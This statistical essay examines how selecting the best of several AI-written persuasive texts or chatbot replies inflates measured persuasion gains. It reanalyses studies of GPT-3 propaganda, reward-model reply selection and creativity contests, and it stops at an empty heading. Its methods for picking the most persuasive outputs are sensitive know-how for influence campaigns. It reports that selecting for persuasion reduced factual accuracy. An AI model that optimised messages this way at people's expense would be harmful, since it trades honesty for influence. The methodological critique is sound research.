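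This drop is an example of *regression toward the mean*, which Francis Galton described in the 19th century. He found that unusually tall parents tend to have children who are taller than average but shorter than their parents. The children of unusually short parents also tend to be closer to average height. In a persuasion study, the worst-scoring texts would on average score higher with new readers, since their first scores were probably unlucky.

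The reliability, ρ, determines how strong the effect is. If ρ is 0.9, a text that scored ten points above the average is expected to score nine points above it in the second test. If ρ is 0.1, it is expected to score one point above. Actual scores vary around these expected values, so a single winner can easily do better the second time.

Selection alone would make the winning text persuade fewer people in a second survey, even if the text, the topic and the population all stayed the same. The argument may also have gone stale, or the public may have become more resistant, but neither change is needed to explain a drop. The drop also isn't a reason to switch to a text that lost the first test, because the losing texts still have lower expected scores than the winner.

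### The 6.3 points again

Applying the formulas in reverse to the GPT-3 study requires the number of outputs per topic, the measured gain and the standard error. The first two are known. To estimate the standard error, this calculation assumes 390 readers per article, roughly what an even split of the survey's readings over 42 articles would give.

With 390 readers and agreement of 46.4%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. Each respondent read only one article per topic, so the three outputs on a topic had different readers and nearly independent errors.

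The measured gain should equal 0.85 times the standard deviation of the measured effects, so a gain of 6.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 7.4 points. Sampling error accounts for about 11% of the variance (2.5²/7.4²). Reliability is therefore about 0.89, and the true effects have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Multiplying the measured gain by the reliability gives a real gain of about 5.6 points. The remaining 0.7 points or so come from the winner's curse.

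If this is right, a fresh sample of readers would have agreed with the selected articles about 52.0% of the time instead of 52.7%. The lead over the original propaganda would have been about 4.6 points instead of 5.3, so luck in the measurement explains little of that lead.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If all three articles on every topic had been equally persuasive, the expected gain would have been 2.1 points, give or take 0.5, far below the actual gain of 6.3. Sampling error alone would produce a gain that large only if each article had as few as about 45 readers.

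The assumption of 390 readers per article has only a modest effect on the estimated real gain. For a gain of 6.3 points, the estimated winner's curse is inversely proportional to the number of readers per article. Goldstein and colleagues mention an edited set of the original propaganda when they explain their length limits. If the survey also showed six edited articles, each article had about 340 readers, and the winner's curse rises from 0.7 to 0.8 points. If the GPT-3 articles had only 200 readers each, it rises to 1.4 points, leaving a real gain of 4.9 points.

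The small number of topics is a more serious weakness. With true differences this large, the gain varies a lot from topic to topic, and an average over six topics has an uncertainty of about 1.4 points. The long-run gain from choosing the best of three could plausibly be between 3.4 and 9.2 points. Across that range, reliability rises from about 0.6 to 0.95 and the winner's curse falls from about 1.3 to 0.5 points, so the reliability estimate of 0.89 is much less precise than two decimal places suggest.

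The calculation also assumes that the articles' true effects follow a bell curve. Sampling errors approximately follow one when hundreds of people read each article, but the true effects may not. For example, the edited prompts may have produced some failures, like the two articles from the original prompts that missed the point.

Suppose that on every topic one article failed and the other two were equally good. Selection would then avoid the failure and pick at random between the good articles. Luck in that choice, the winner's curse, would add 0.56 × 2.5, or about 1.4 points. That is twice the original estimate but still less than a quarter of the gain. The remaining 4.9 points would be real, and the failed articles would have to score about 15 points below the others to produce them.

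The meaning of the real gain depends on how the articles' scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, selection picks out articles that are better than GPT-3's usual work. If each topic has one failure and two good articles, selection only removes the failures, which a careful person could have done without a survey. A gain of 6.3 points fits both patterns, so telling them apart would require the scores of the individual articles.

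If the true effects were evenly spaced, by contrast, luck would matter less than in the original estimate. The gap between neighboring effects would be about 7 points, or 2.8 standard errors, and by Smith and Winkler's corrected figures the overstatement would be 0.08 standard errors, or 0.2 points. The estimated overstatement can therefore range from 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the pattern assumed. It is at most 2.1 points under any of the patterns, so at least 4.2 of the 6.3 points are real, provided that the assumed number of readers is about right and the six topics weren't unusually lucky.

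Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish the winner's curse from *regret*, the amount a decision maker loses by choosing an option that isn't truly the best. Someone using the survey to choose articles might care about regret instead. With the estimates above, the truly best article on each topic would be about 5.9 points better than the average article, and the article chosen by the survey about 5.6 points better, so the regret is about 0.3 points. A survey of this size would therefore have been a good way to choose among GPT-3's articles, even though it somewhat overstated how persuasive the chosen ones were.

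Berman and colleagues also note that researchers measure the winner's curse against two standards. The chosen articles' measured score is 0.7 points above their own true effect, but only about 0.4 points above the true effect of the best articles available. The difference is called the regret. The first comparison is useful for estimating how the chosen articles would affect other readers, and the second for estimating how persuasive GPT-3's best articles were, whether or not the survey identified them.

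### When luck makes up most of the gain

The GPT-3 study had large true differences between texts and fairly small errors. Suppose instead that a model's texts are nearly alike, with a true spread of 1 point, and that the study has a standard error of 3 points for each text. About 280 readers per text would give that standard error for a percentage near 50%, so the study isn't especially small. The researchers test five texts and keep the best.

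The measured effects have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 points. Multiplying by 1.16 gives a measured gain of about 3.7 points. Reliability is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so only about 0.4 points of the gain are real and the other 3.3 are luck. Even selecting on the true effects would have raised the average by only about 1.2 points, because their standard deviation is just 1 point.

An error of this size can reverse a comparison. Suppose a human text is truly 2 points more persuasive than the model's average text. On average, the model's selected text will appear to be 1.7 points ahead of the human text when it is really 1.6 points behind. Someone who published the selected text instead of the human one would persuade fewer people, unlike in the earlier example with texts at 40%, 45% and 50%.

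The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues with 24 models gives a more realistic sense of scale. They didn't report a best message per issue, but the effect of doing so can be estimated from the standard deviation between their messages, which was 3.42 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 points after adjustment for party and similar variables, a message with 81 readers, roughly the number for the most advanced models, has a standard error of 2.8 points. Choosing the best of three messages would then produce a measured gain of about 3.7 points, of which roughly 2.2 would be real.

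Each message from the smallest models had only about 12 readers, which implies a standard error of 7.2 points. If these messages had the same true spread, the measured gain from selection would be about 6.8 points, of which only 1.2 would be real. The measured gain would be almost twice as large as in the data with more readers, but the real gain would be about half as large. A large rise after selection is therefore not evidence that selection worked well unless we also know how precisely the study measured each text.

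Dividing a fixed number of readers among more texts has a similar drawback, though it may still be worthwhile. At 390 readers per article, three articles on one topic use 1,170 readers. If GPT-3 had written ten articles per topic for the same readers, each would have had 117. With a true spread of 7 points, the measured gain would rise from 6.3 to about 12.9 points. The real part would rise from 5.6 to 9.0, because there would be more good articles to find, and the winner's curse would rise from 0.7 to 3.9. A propagandist would prefer ten articles because the chosen ones would be more persuasive, but a researcher who reported the winners' scores without correction would overstate their effect by much more.

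### Two meanings of "by construction"

Stafford's objection that the average rises by construction has different consequences for the measured effect and the true effect.

Keeping the highest-scoring texts always raises the measured average when the scores differ, even if the texts are equally persuasive. In that case, the rise reflects only which readers happened to take part, and it would disappear if other people read the same texts.

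If the texts truly differ and the measurements are good, the true average of the selected texts also rises. This rise is real in that other readers would respond more strongly to the selected texts than to the rest. But it follows by definition, whoever wrote the texts, because the best of several unequal texts is better than their average. The fact that the average rises is therefore not evidence that a model writes well. A poor writer with uneven work could gain more from selection than a good writer with consistent work.

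The size of the real part has to be measured, so Stafford goes too far in dismissing the result as meaningless. The estimate of 5.6 points implies that GPT-3's articles on the same topic differed in persuasiveness by about 7 points, several times the 1-point gap between its average article and the original propaganda. That is useful to anyone deciding whether to test drafts before publishing. In the example with five similar texts, the real part was 0.4 points and the spurious part 3.3, so testing would have achieved almost nothing, even though the reported rise would have looked worthwhile.

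## How much is gained when outputs are chosen before the test?

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), people read five AI-written messages and picked the one they expected to be most persuasive. Their choices seem to have added about one point on a 100-point opinion scale compared with picking at random, though the true gain could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly two points. In another set of experiments, an AI model trained to predict persuasion chose among replies. This added 2.3 points when the replies came from open-source models, but only 0.6 points when they came from more advanced models. The researchers measured all these gains on people whose answers had played no part in the choice, so the winner's curse does not inflate them.

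### Why new readers remove the winner's curse

In the earlier example, three equally persuasive texts had a true figure of 45%, but the top scorer reached 48% by luck. Instead of keeping the top scorer, the researcher could have an editor read the texts and pick one before the survey. The editor can't know which text will happen to get unusually agreeable readers, so the chosen text is as likely to be unlucky as lucky. Over many repetitions, its score averages 45%, the true figure.

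When an output is chosen before the test, errors in the testers' answers can't influence the choice. The chosen output's measured effect is therefore right on average, and an ordinary confidence interval around it is valid, even if the choice was a poor one.

A campaign could also choose outputs by running a pilot survey with other people, because the choice only has to be independent of the readers who supply the final score.

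When outputs are chosen before the test, selection is not guaranteed to raise the average. An editor with poor judgment might pick the weakest text every time, and those texts would then do worse than average with new readers. So if the chosen texts do better than average, that is evidence that the texts differ in persuasiveness and that the editor can recognize the better ones.

### What a chooser should expect to gain

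The expected gain depends on the number of outputs, on how much they differ, and on how well the chooser's opinion tracks their true effects:

expected gain = r × c(n) × σ

As before, σ is the standard deviation of the outputs' true effects, and c(n) is the multiplier for the best of n, such as 0.85 for three outputs. The new quantity, r, is the correlation across outputs between the judge's score and the true effect. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who does no better than picking at random, and negative for one who tends to prefer the weaker texts.

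The formula holds if the chooser scores every output, the scores follow a bell curve, and true effects rise in a straight line with the scores. The highest of n scores is on average c(n) standard deviations above the mean score, and each standard deviation of score corresponds to an expected increase of r × σ in true effect. The expected gain is therefore c(n) × r × σ.

For example, suppose a judge picks one of five messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of 3.42 points, the spread between messages in the experiment with 24 models. A perfect judge would gain 1.16 × 3.42, or about 4.0 points. A judge with an r of 0.25 would gain a quarter of that, or 1.0 point.

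| Chooser's r | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

The table gives the expected gain in points for the same spread of 3.42. With a mediocre judge, the gain grows slowly as more outputs are generated. At an r of 0.25, going from three outputs to 12 adds about 0.7 points, the same as keeping three outputs and doubling r to 0.5.

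The formula also applies when researchers choose outputs by survey. The correlation between measured and true effects, r, is the square root of the reliability. The survey of GPT-3's articles had an estimated reliability of 0.89, so its r was about 0.94. With three outputs and a spread of 7 points, the real gain is 5.6 points, the same as before.

If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier for the 24-model experiment, a judge with an r of 0.25 chooses about as well as a survey with four readers per message, and a judge with an r of 0.5 chooses about as well as a survey with 18. A small pilot survey can therefore choose better than a mediocre judge.

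### Laypeople choosing among GPT-3's messages

Bai and colleagues ran their experiments in November and December 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For Study 1, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages in favor of a total smoking ban in public places, all from one prompt that asked for about 200 words. The researchers then recruited 300 curators, all of whom supported the ban with a score of at least 60 out of 100. Each curator read five randomly drawn messages and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade a future participant.

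The test used 1,203 other people. They answered five questions about the ban, read a text, and answered the questions again. The researchers randomly assigned them to read one of four things:

- a GPT-3 message drawn at random from the 50
- a GPT-3 message that a curator had picked
- a message written by a layperson
- a text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing

Study 2 tested the same four kinds of text on 2,016 people, using a more divisive policy, a ban on assault weapons. The human messages came from 50 supporters of the ban, who competed for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message.

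| | Study 1: smoking | Study 2: assault weapons | Both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random AI message, compared with control | 3.62 | 1.81 | – |
| Picked AI message, compared with control | 5.04 | 2.35 | – |
| Human message, compared with control | 3.36 | 2.35 | – |
| Picked minus random AI message | 1.45 (−0.43 to 3.34) | 0.52 (−0.70 to 1.74) | 0.94 (−0.01 to 1.88) |
| Picked AI message minus human message | 1.68 (−0.26 to 3.62) | 0.01 (−1.20 to 1.23) | 0.56 (−0.94 to 2.06) |

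The figures are points on the 0-to-100 support scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The random messages came from the whole pool, including those the curators liked, so the fourth row is the gain from selection.

The picked messages did better than the random ones in both studies, but neither difference is statistically significant. The combined interval only just includes zero, and weighting the two studies by their precision gives a similar estimate, about 0.8 points. A small gain is more likely than none, but the studies were too small to establish it. Detecting a true gain of 0.94 points four times out of five would take roughly 2,000 readers in each group, and the two studies together had about 790.

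Bai and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favor "no difference" between picked and random messages by about 8 to 1 in Study 1 and 23 to 1 in Study 2. The ratios are less decisive than they sound because they depend on how large a difference the rival hypothesis predicts. If it predicts large differences, even a true gain of one point will fit "no difference" better.

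The picked messages didn't clearly improve readers' opinions of the policies in other ways. Readers of picked messages rated the policies as 1.0 point smarter, 1.1 points less compassionate and 0.2 points less ethical than readers of random messages did, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The picked messages also did not differ significantly from the human ones. They were 1.68 points ahead in Study 1 and level in Study 2. These results don't establish that curation moved GPT-3 ahead of the laypeople, though it may have done so slightly.

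#### What the same data would have shown without curators

Each message in the random group of Study 1 had about six readers. Judging by the width of the published intervals, individual answers had a standard deviation of about 11 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions. With six readers, a single message's measured effect would have a standard error of about 4.5 points.

Suppose Bai and colleagues had skipped the curators, divided the 50 messages into groups of five and kept the top scorer in each group. Even if all 50 messages had been equally persuasive, the winners would have appeared to beat the average by about 5 points through luck alone. That is more than three times the 1.45 points that the curators' picks gained with new readers.

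#### How good were the curators?

If the messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 3.42 points, a gain of 0.94 points implies an r of about 0.24, with a plausible range from 0 to just under 0.5. But the 50 messages may well have been more alike, since one model wrote them all from one prompt. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the same gain implies an r of about 0.4. Six readers per message are too few to measure the standard deviation, so the gain could have come from average judges choosing among similar messages or from poor judges choosing among varied ones.

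The experiments also tested only selection by individuals. In Study 1, an average of about 30 curators saw each message. If their mistakes were largely independent, combining their votes would have produced a better ranking than any single curator's choice. Combining votes would more closely test Goldstein and colleagues' suggestion that propagandists could crowdsource the selection.

### How well can people tell what will persuade?

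In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages in a survey experiment with 23,167 people. Campaigners had used the messages on 21 issues, such as legalizing marijuana and canceling student debt. The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners, who choose messages for a living, and 21,247 laypeople to predict those effects.

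Political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade people, according to Yale University's press release *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Most of the practitioners (91%) said they were directly involved in developing messages, but neither experience nor expertise on an issue made them better at identifying the effective ones.

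Noise in the measured effects may account for some of this poor result. The experiment produced 67,215 observations, or at most about 390 per message. If the true effects differed by only about a point, and individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect judge's predictions would correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.6. But noise can't fully explain a result close to chance unless the messages hardly differed in their effects, in which case choosing well would have gained little.

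Campaigns often ask members of the target audience which message seems more persuasive. Researchers compared such ratings with measured effects for 151 pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance.

If ratings and true effects both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the ratings order a pair correctly is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians. A success rate of 58% then corresponds to an r of about 0.25. This is close to the curators' 0.24, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence because, with 151 pairs, the plausible range is about 50% to 66% for the success rate, or 0 to nearly 0.5 for r. Errors in the measured effects also push the success rate toward 50%, so the ratings may track true effects somewhat better than this suggests.

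An r of 0.25 is still useful, because a judge who picks the more persuasive message in only 58% of pairs gets a quarter of the gain that perfect judgment would bring, and reading five short messages takes almost no time.

#### A correlation across people is the wrong evidence

The meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* reports an average correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people found a message and their attitudes, and concludes that such ratings are valuable when developing a campaign. However, this correlation is across people, so it doesn't show that the messages rated more persuasive are the ones that affect attitudes more, which is what choosing a message requires.

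Suppose message A gets an average rating of 6 out of 10 and moves readers' opinions by 2 points on average, while message B gets an average rating of 5 and moves them by 4 points. Suppose also that, among the readers of each message, those who gave higher ratings moved further, perhaps because they were more open to the argument. The correlation across all readers can then be strongly positive, even though a campaign that chose the higher-rated message would choose the less persuasive one. The 0.41 therefore can't be used as r in the formula.

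Messages that receive different ratings can also turn out to work equally well. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants in two pretests rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages in an experiment in which each person saw only one. All four strengthened people's intention to follow health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but across three studies none consistently beat a standard public health message.

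One of them, an appeal to reciprocity, had looked better than the standard message in an earlier study. When the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, the advantage was no longer significant. They suggest that the first result may have been a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime. A false positive would be an example of the winner's curse, since the researchers had singled out this message for its earlier score.

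#### Bad forecasts can still rank messages

In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) analyzed 640 professional behavioral scientists' predictions of experimental results. The scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. Their predictions were both biased and noisy.

This is weaker evidence against expert choice than it seems, because only the ranking matters for selection, which is why the formula uses a correlation. Someone who predicts that every message will have ten times its true effect makes large errors but would still choose the best message every time. Predicting no effect for every message may produce smaller errors, but it gives them all the same score and so can't help anyone choose.

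In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Americans' mask-wearing and attitudes to masks. All the groups overestimated the effects, but their predictions correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople. Seven messages are weaker evidence than the 172 from political campaigns, where expertise didn't help, but the result is a reason not to assume that r is always close to zero.

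### A reward model as the chooser

An AI model that chooses outputs can learn from far more examples than a person could read. For their conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations in which chatbots had tried to change people's minds about British politics. This made it a *reward model*, which scores another model's outputs. It used the conversation so far to predict how much the person's opinion would have changed by the end.

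Hackenburg and colleagues used the reward model to choose each chatbot reply from 12 candidates in their second study and 20 in their third. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with or without this selection, so the difference between the groups measures the gain from selection.

| Chatbots | Candidates per turn | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models (Llama 3.1 8B and 405B), Study 2 | 12 | +2.32 points |
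| Advanced models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5), Study 2 | 12 | −0.08 points |
| Advanced models (two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3), Study 3 | 20 | +0.80 points |
| Advanced models, both studies | 12 or 20 | +0.63 points |

Without selection, the open-source models moved opinions by 7.3 points on average, and selection increased this by nearly a third. The advanced models averaged 9.8 points without selection and gained about 6% from it. Selection raised the smaller Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

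Both 2.32 and 0.63 are statistically significant. The reward model chose at every turn and conversations averaged seven turns, so each choice needed to add only about a third of a point to produce the 2.32-point gain.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection did less for advanced models because their replies are more consistent, so the reward model chooses among candidates that differ less. In the formula, this means a smaller σ. The number of candidates can't explain the smaller gain, since the advanced models in Study 3 had more of them, and going from 12 candidates to 20 raises c(n) only from 1.63 to 1.87. The slightly negative result in Study 2 is also compatible with a small gain, because that comparison used about 4,200 conversations, compared with about 18,400 in Study 3.

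These gains probably understate what a reward model can do. Each conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies, and the reward model could choose only among replies that followed the assigned strategy. The strategies differed in persuasiveness. For example, telling the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence worked 2.29 points better than simply telling it to be persuasive. A reward model that could also choose between strategies would have had replies that varied more in persuasiveness to pick from.

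With the open-source models, choosing replies for persuasiveness also added about 1.2 checkable claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model scored replies only on expected persuasion, so inaccuracy did not in itself lower a reply's score.

#### Learning from the winners alone

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried *supervised fine-tuning*, training chatbots to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. To choose these conversations, they dropped the weakest models, predicted each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion and background, and kept the quarter of conversations in which opinion moved furthest beyond the prediction. The resulting chatbots were only 0.26 points more persuasive than the originals, a difference that wasn't significant.

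The winner's curse is a likely reason, though Hackenburg and colleagues don't give it as one. Each conversation had a single participant, so its score mostly reflected how that person happened to respond. Many of the "best" conversations were probably ordinary ones with people who were easy to persuade or whose answers shifted by chance. The reward model was also trained on unsuccessful conversations, so it could learn patterns that separated successes from failures across thousands of people, and much of the luck would cancel out.

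### Discarding outputs that fail at the task

Checking whether a message makes the intended argument is much easier than predicting how many minds it will change. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 24-model experiment, found that larger models may persuade better because their messages pass this check more often.

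The researchers gave each message a three-point score, called *task completion*, for legibility, topic and side. Two of them rated 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of their judgments. GPT-4 then matched the human ratings 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to rate all the messages, including those written by humans. The scores required no information about how readers had responded.

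Persuasiveness rose by about 1.26 points with each 2.7-fold increase in model size. But when the researchers adjusted for task completion, that link shrank toward zero and was no longer significant. Message length, readability, vocabulary, and moral or emotional language didn't significantly predict persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. They couldn't randomly assign a model's size or its task-completion score, so the score may be a proxy for some other ability they didn't measure. They also ran this analysis after the main one and hadn't planned it.

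If the explanation is right, a content filter can erase most of the difference between a small model and a large one. Suppose half of a small model's messages make the intended argument and move opinion by 8 points, while the other half are off topic and have no effect. The small model's average effect is 4 points. If a large model's messages all make the argument and move opinion by 8 points, the large model is twice as persuasive, but this difference disappears when a researcher drops the off-topic messages.

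Both results are correct. The unfiltered average describes the model's typical output, while the filtered average shows how persuasive the model is when it follows its instructions. The filtered average matters more to someone who reads every draft and discards the failures, but that person needs about two drafts from the small model for each usable message. A study that reports only the filtered average should therefore state what share of outputs it discarded, so that readers can see that the small model fails half the time.

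A content filter raises the average by the share of outputs that failed times the gap between the averages of successful and failed outputs. In the GPT-3 study, where two of 18 articles failed, the filter raised the average by 2.1 points. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect task-completion scores in 2024, which left no failures to remove, so filtering the output of current models this way would probably change very little.

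This also means that r depends on the outputs as well as on the person choosing. A reader who can spot failures but can't rank acceptable texts will have a high r when many outputs fail and an r near zero when none do. The political practitioners were judging real campaign messages, all of which somebody had already considered good enough to use. Their poor predictions don't show that people would be equally bad at choosing among GPT-3's articles, some of which missed the point entirely.

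How much a propagandist could have gained by reading three GPT-3 articles on each topic and picking one depends on how the articles' true effects varied. If the effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points, a reader with an r of 0.25 would have gained 0.25 × 0.85 × 7, or about 1.5 points. Agreement would have risen from 46.4% to 47.9%, roughly level with the original propaganda's 47.4%. If each topic had one clear failure and two equally good articles, a reader who spotted every failure would have raised agreement to 51.3%, a gain of 4.9 points, which matches the survey's estimate of the real gain in that case.

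## When is it fair to set the best of several outputs against human texts?

Comparing a model's best output with the best human text is fair under *matched selection*, when researchers pick both by the same rule from the same number of candidates. In the GPT-3 study, Goldstein and colleagues kept the best of the model's three articles per topic but had only one per topic from the propagandists. If the propagandists had also supplied three versions that varied as much as GPT-3's, the best versions would probably have scored about 53.7%, one point above GPT-3's 52.7%.

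Comparing the best of several model outputs with an unselected human text can still be useful for estimating what a model would add to a campaign. A campaign that can generate and test many texts will publish the best one, and it may have only a single human-written article to use instead. The result then depends on how well the campaign can identify the best text and how much that selection costs.

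### Three attempts for each side

Testing GPT-3's selected articles on new readers would not make the comparison fair, because GPT-3 would still have had three attempts at each topic and the propagandists only one. By the earlier estimate, the new test would only reduce the selected articles' lead from 5.3 points to about 4.6.

Adding GPT-3's selection gain of 6.3 points to the original articles' 47.4% gives the propagandists the same advantage and a score of 53.7%. Both best-of-three scores then include some luck, and with new readers they would fall to about 53.0% for the propagandists and 52.0% for GPT-3. The propagandists lead by one point either way, as they do without selection. If both sides have the same number of texts, the same spread and the same number of readers per text, selection raises both scores equally.

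This calculation assumes that the six original articles were typical of what the propagandists could write. If each was already the best of several drafts, adding the full 6.3 points would count some of the selection twice. The calculation also assumes that human versions of the same article would vary as much as GPT-3's, which nobody has measured. GPT-3's selected articles would stay ahead if the true spread of the human versions was below about 5.9 points, compared with an estimated 7 for GPT-3's. Six topics are too few to tell these cases apart, so a matched comparison would most likely end close to a tie.

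The same imbalance can arise when someone chooses the outputs before the test. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a 2024 study, compared AI-generated research ideas with ideas from human researchers, then repeated the comparison after a person had re-ranked the AI's ideas. On one of five measures, the AI's lead rose from a statistically insignificant 0.24 points to a significant 0.66. On novelty, its lead fell from 0.94 to 0.86. Nobody re-ranked the human ideas, so the larger lead comes from a comparison in which only the AI's ideas had this extra selection.

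### When the weaker source has the better best text

Picking the best of the same number of texts from each source leaves the gap between them unchanged only if both sources vary equally in persuasiveness. Suppose a model's texts average 46% agreement with a true spread of 7 points, and human texts average 47% with a true spread of 4. The next table shows the expected score of the truly best text from each source.

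| Texts from each source | Model's best | Humans' best | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 47.0% | −1.0 |
| 2 | 49.9% | 49.3% | +0.7 |
| 3 | 51.9% | 50.4% | +1.5 |
| 10 | 56.8% | 53.2% | +3.6 |

(The leads are calculated before rounding.) The model's texts are worse on average, but its best text beats the best human text once each side has at least two to choose from. The model's texts vary more in quality, so it produces more failures, which selection discards, but also more unusually good texts.

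By the earlier formula, keeping the best of n texts raises the model's average by c(n) × 7 points and the humans' by c(n) × 4. The model overtakes the humans when the difference, c(n) × 3, exceeds its one-point deficit. With two texts, c(n) is 0.56, so the model gains 1.7 points on the humans, enough to overtake them.

Which side comes out ahead also depends on who chooses the texts. A judge whose opinions correlate with true effects at 0.25 gets only a quarter of each gain, so the model would need seven texts per side instead of two to overtake the humans. With three texts per side, replacing a large survey with this judge would change the winner from the model to the humans.

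In this example, someone who will publish every text unread should therefore prefer the human source, while someone who can test ten drafts and publish the most persuasive one should prefer the model.

### Averages and best ideas in creativity research

Researchers who study product ideas have long cared more about the best idea than the average one, because a company can discard the rest. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) explains that the quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and their variance.

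Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 ideas from GPT-4 with 200 ideas that MBA students had produced in 2021, all for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. The human ideas were a random sample from a larger pool. About 20 college-age people rated each idea by how likely they were to buy the product. When all 400 ideas were ranked together, 35 of the top 40 came from GPT-4 and five from the students.

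The selection was matched, since both sides entered the same number of ideas and had to meet the same threshold. Random error in the ratings is unlikely to have created GPT-4's lead, because it affected both sides and tends to make two groups look more alike at the top.

The comparison was less even in one respect, because the prompt for half of GPT-4's ideas included six ideas that had scored well in earlier years of the class. GPT-4 produced the other 100 from the same prompt the students had received, and 15 of them reached the top tenth (40 ideas), compared with five of the students' 200. On this stricter comparison, GPT-4's ideas were six times as likely as the students' to reach the top tenth, instead of seven times.

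GPT-4's average purchase intent was also higher, at 46% to 49% compared with 40% for the students, so GPT-4 did better on both the average and the best ideas. Its quality ratings varied about as much as the students' did, even though Terwiesch and colleagues found that its ideas were less varied in content. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) likewise reports that GPT-4's ideas usually resembled each other more than those of human groups did. Evidence that a model repeats itself therefore doesn't show how much its outputs differ in persuasiveness.

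In other studies, comparing averages and comparing the best outputs led to different conclusions. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, partly because some people gave poor answers, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots'. The humans may have had more chances to produce an exceptional idea because there were 256 of them.

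*Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, a replication, found that under the original instructions, AI systems scored significantly higher than people on both the average and the best idea. When people received better instructions and more time, the AI systems kept their lead on the average, but their lead on the best idea was no longer significant. Matching the number of ideas is therefore not enough for a fair comparison if one side works under worse conditions.

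More recent systems have done better on this kind of test. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of language models produced all 60 ideas that ranked in the top ten for creativity on their task. Such a count also depends on how many ideas each side entered, since a side with ten times as many ideas will tend to fill more of the top ten even if its ideas are no better.

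### How the human texts were chosen

Human texts often go through some selection before a study begins, so taking one human text per topic doesn't mean that nobody selected it.

The propaganda in the GPT-3 study passed through at least three filters. Somebody published it, investigative journalists or researchers exposed it as part of a covert campaign, and Goldstein and colleagues picked six of the exposed articles. Publication probably removed some bad drafts. Exposure may have favored clumsy articles, which may be easier to trace, or successful ones, which may attract more investigators. Only 52.4% of readers thought the original articles were well written.

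Exposed articles from propaganda campaigns are a realistic benchmark for what those campaigns published, but a weaker one for what skilled propagandists could write. Nobody knows how much better or worse the campaigns' unexposed articles were.

Many other studies use laypeople, whose effort depends on their incentives. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, warn that comparing an AI with unmotivated people can exaggerate its advantage. They paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answers they promoted, and paid quiz takers for correct answers. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when chatting with a person. The persuaders' bonus made lack of effort a less likely explanation for the gap, but they were still randomly chosen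 survey participants rather than skilled persuaders.

Professional material is a harder test in principle. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4's messages rivaled those of human persuasion experts and beat them on some issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Campaign staff had presumably chosen those advertisements over other drafts, but political practitioners barely beat chance at predicting which messages persuade, so the chosen advertisements may not have been much more persuasive than the rejected drafts.

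Differences like these make it hard to combine studies. In their meta-analysis, Hölbling and colleagues recorded each study's model, subject, text length and several other features, but not how the researchers chose the human persuaders or texts. The average difference between models and people, which was almost zero, therefore combines comparisons with paid laypeople, exposed propaganda and other benchmarks. The model, the type of conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies, which leaves little for the choice of benchmark to explain. But with only 12 comparisons, three factors can fit the data well partly by chance.

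### Human persuaders chosen for their skill

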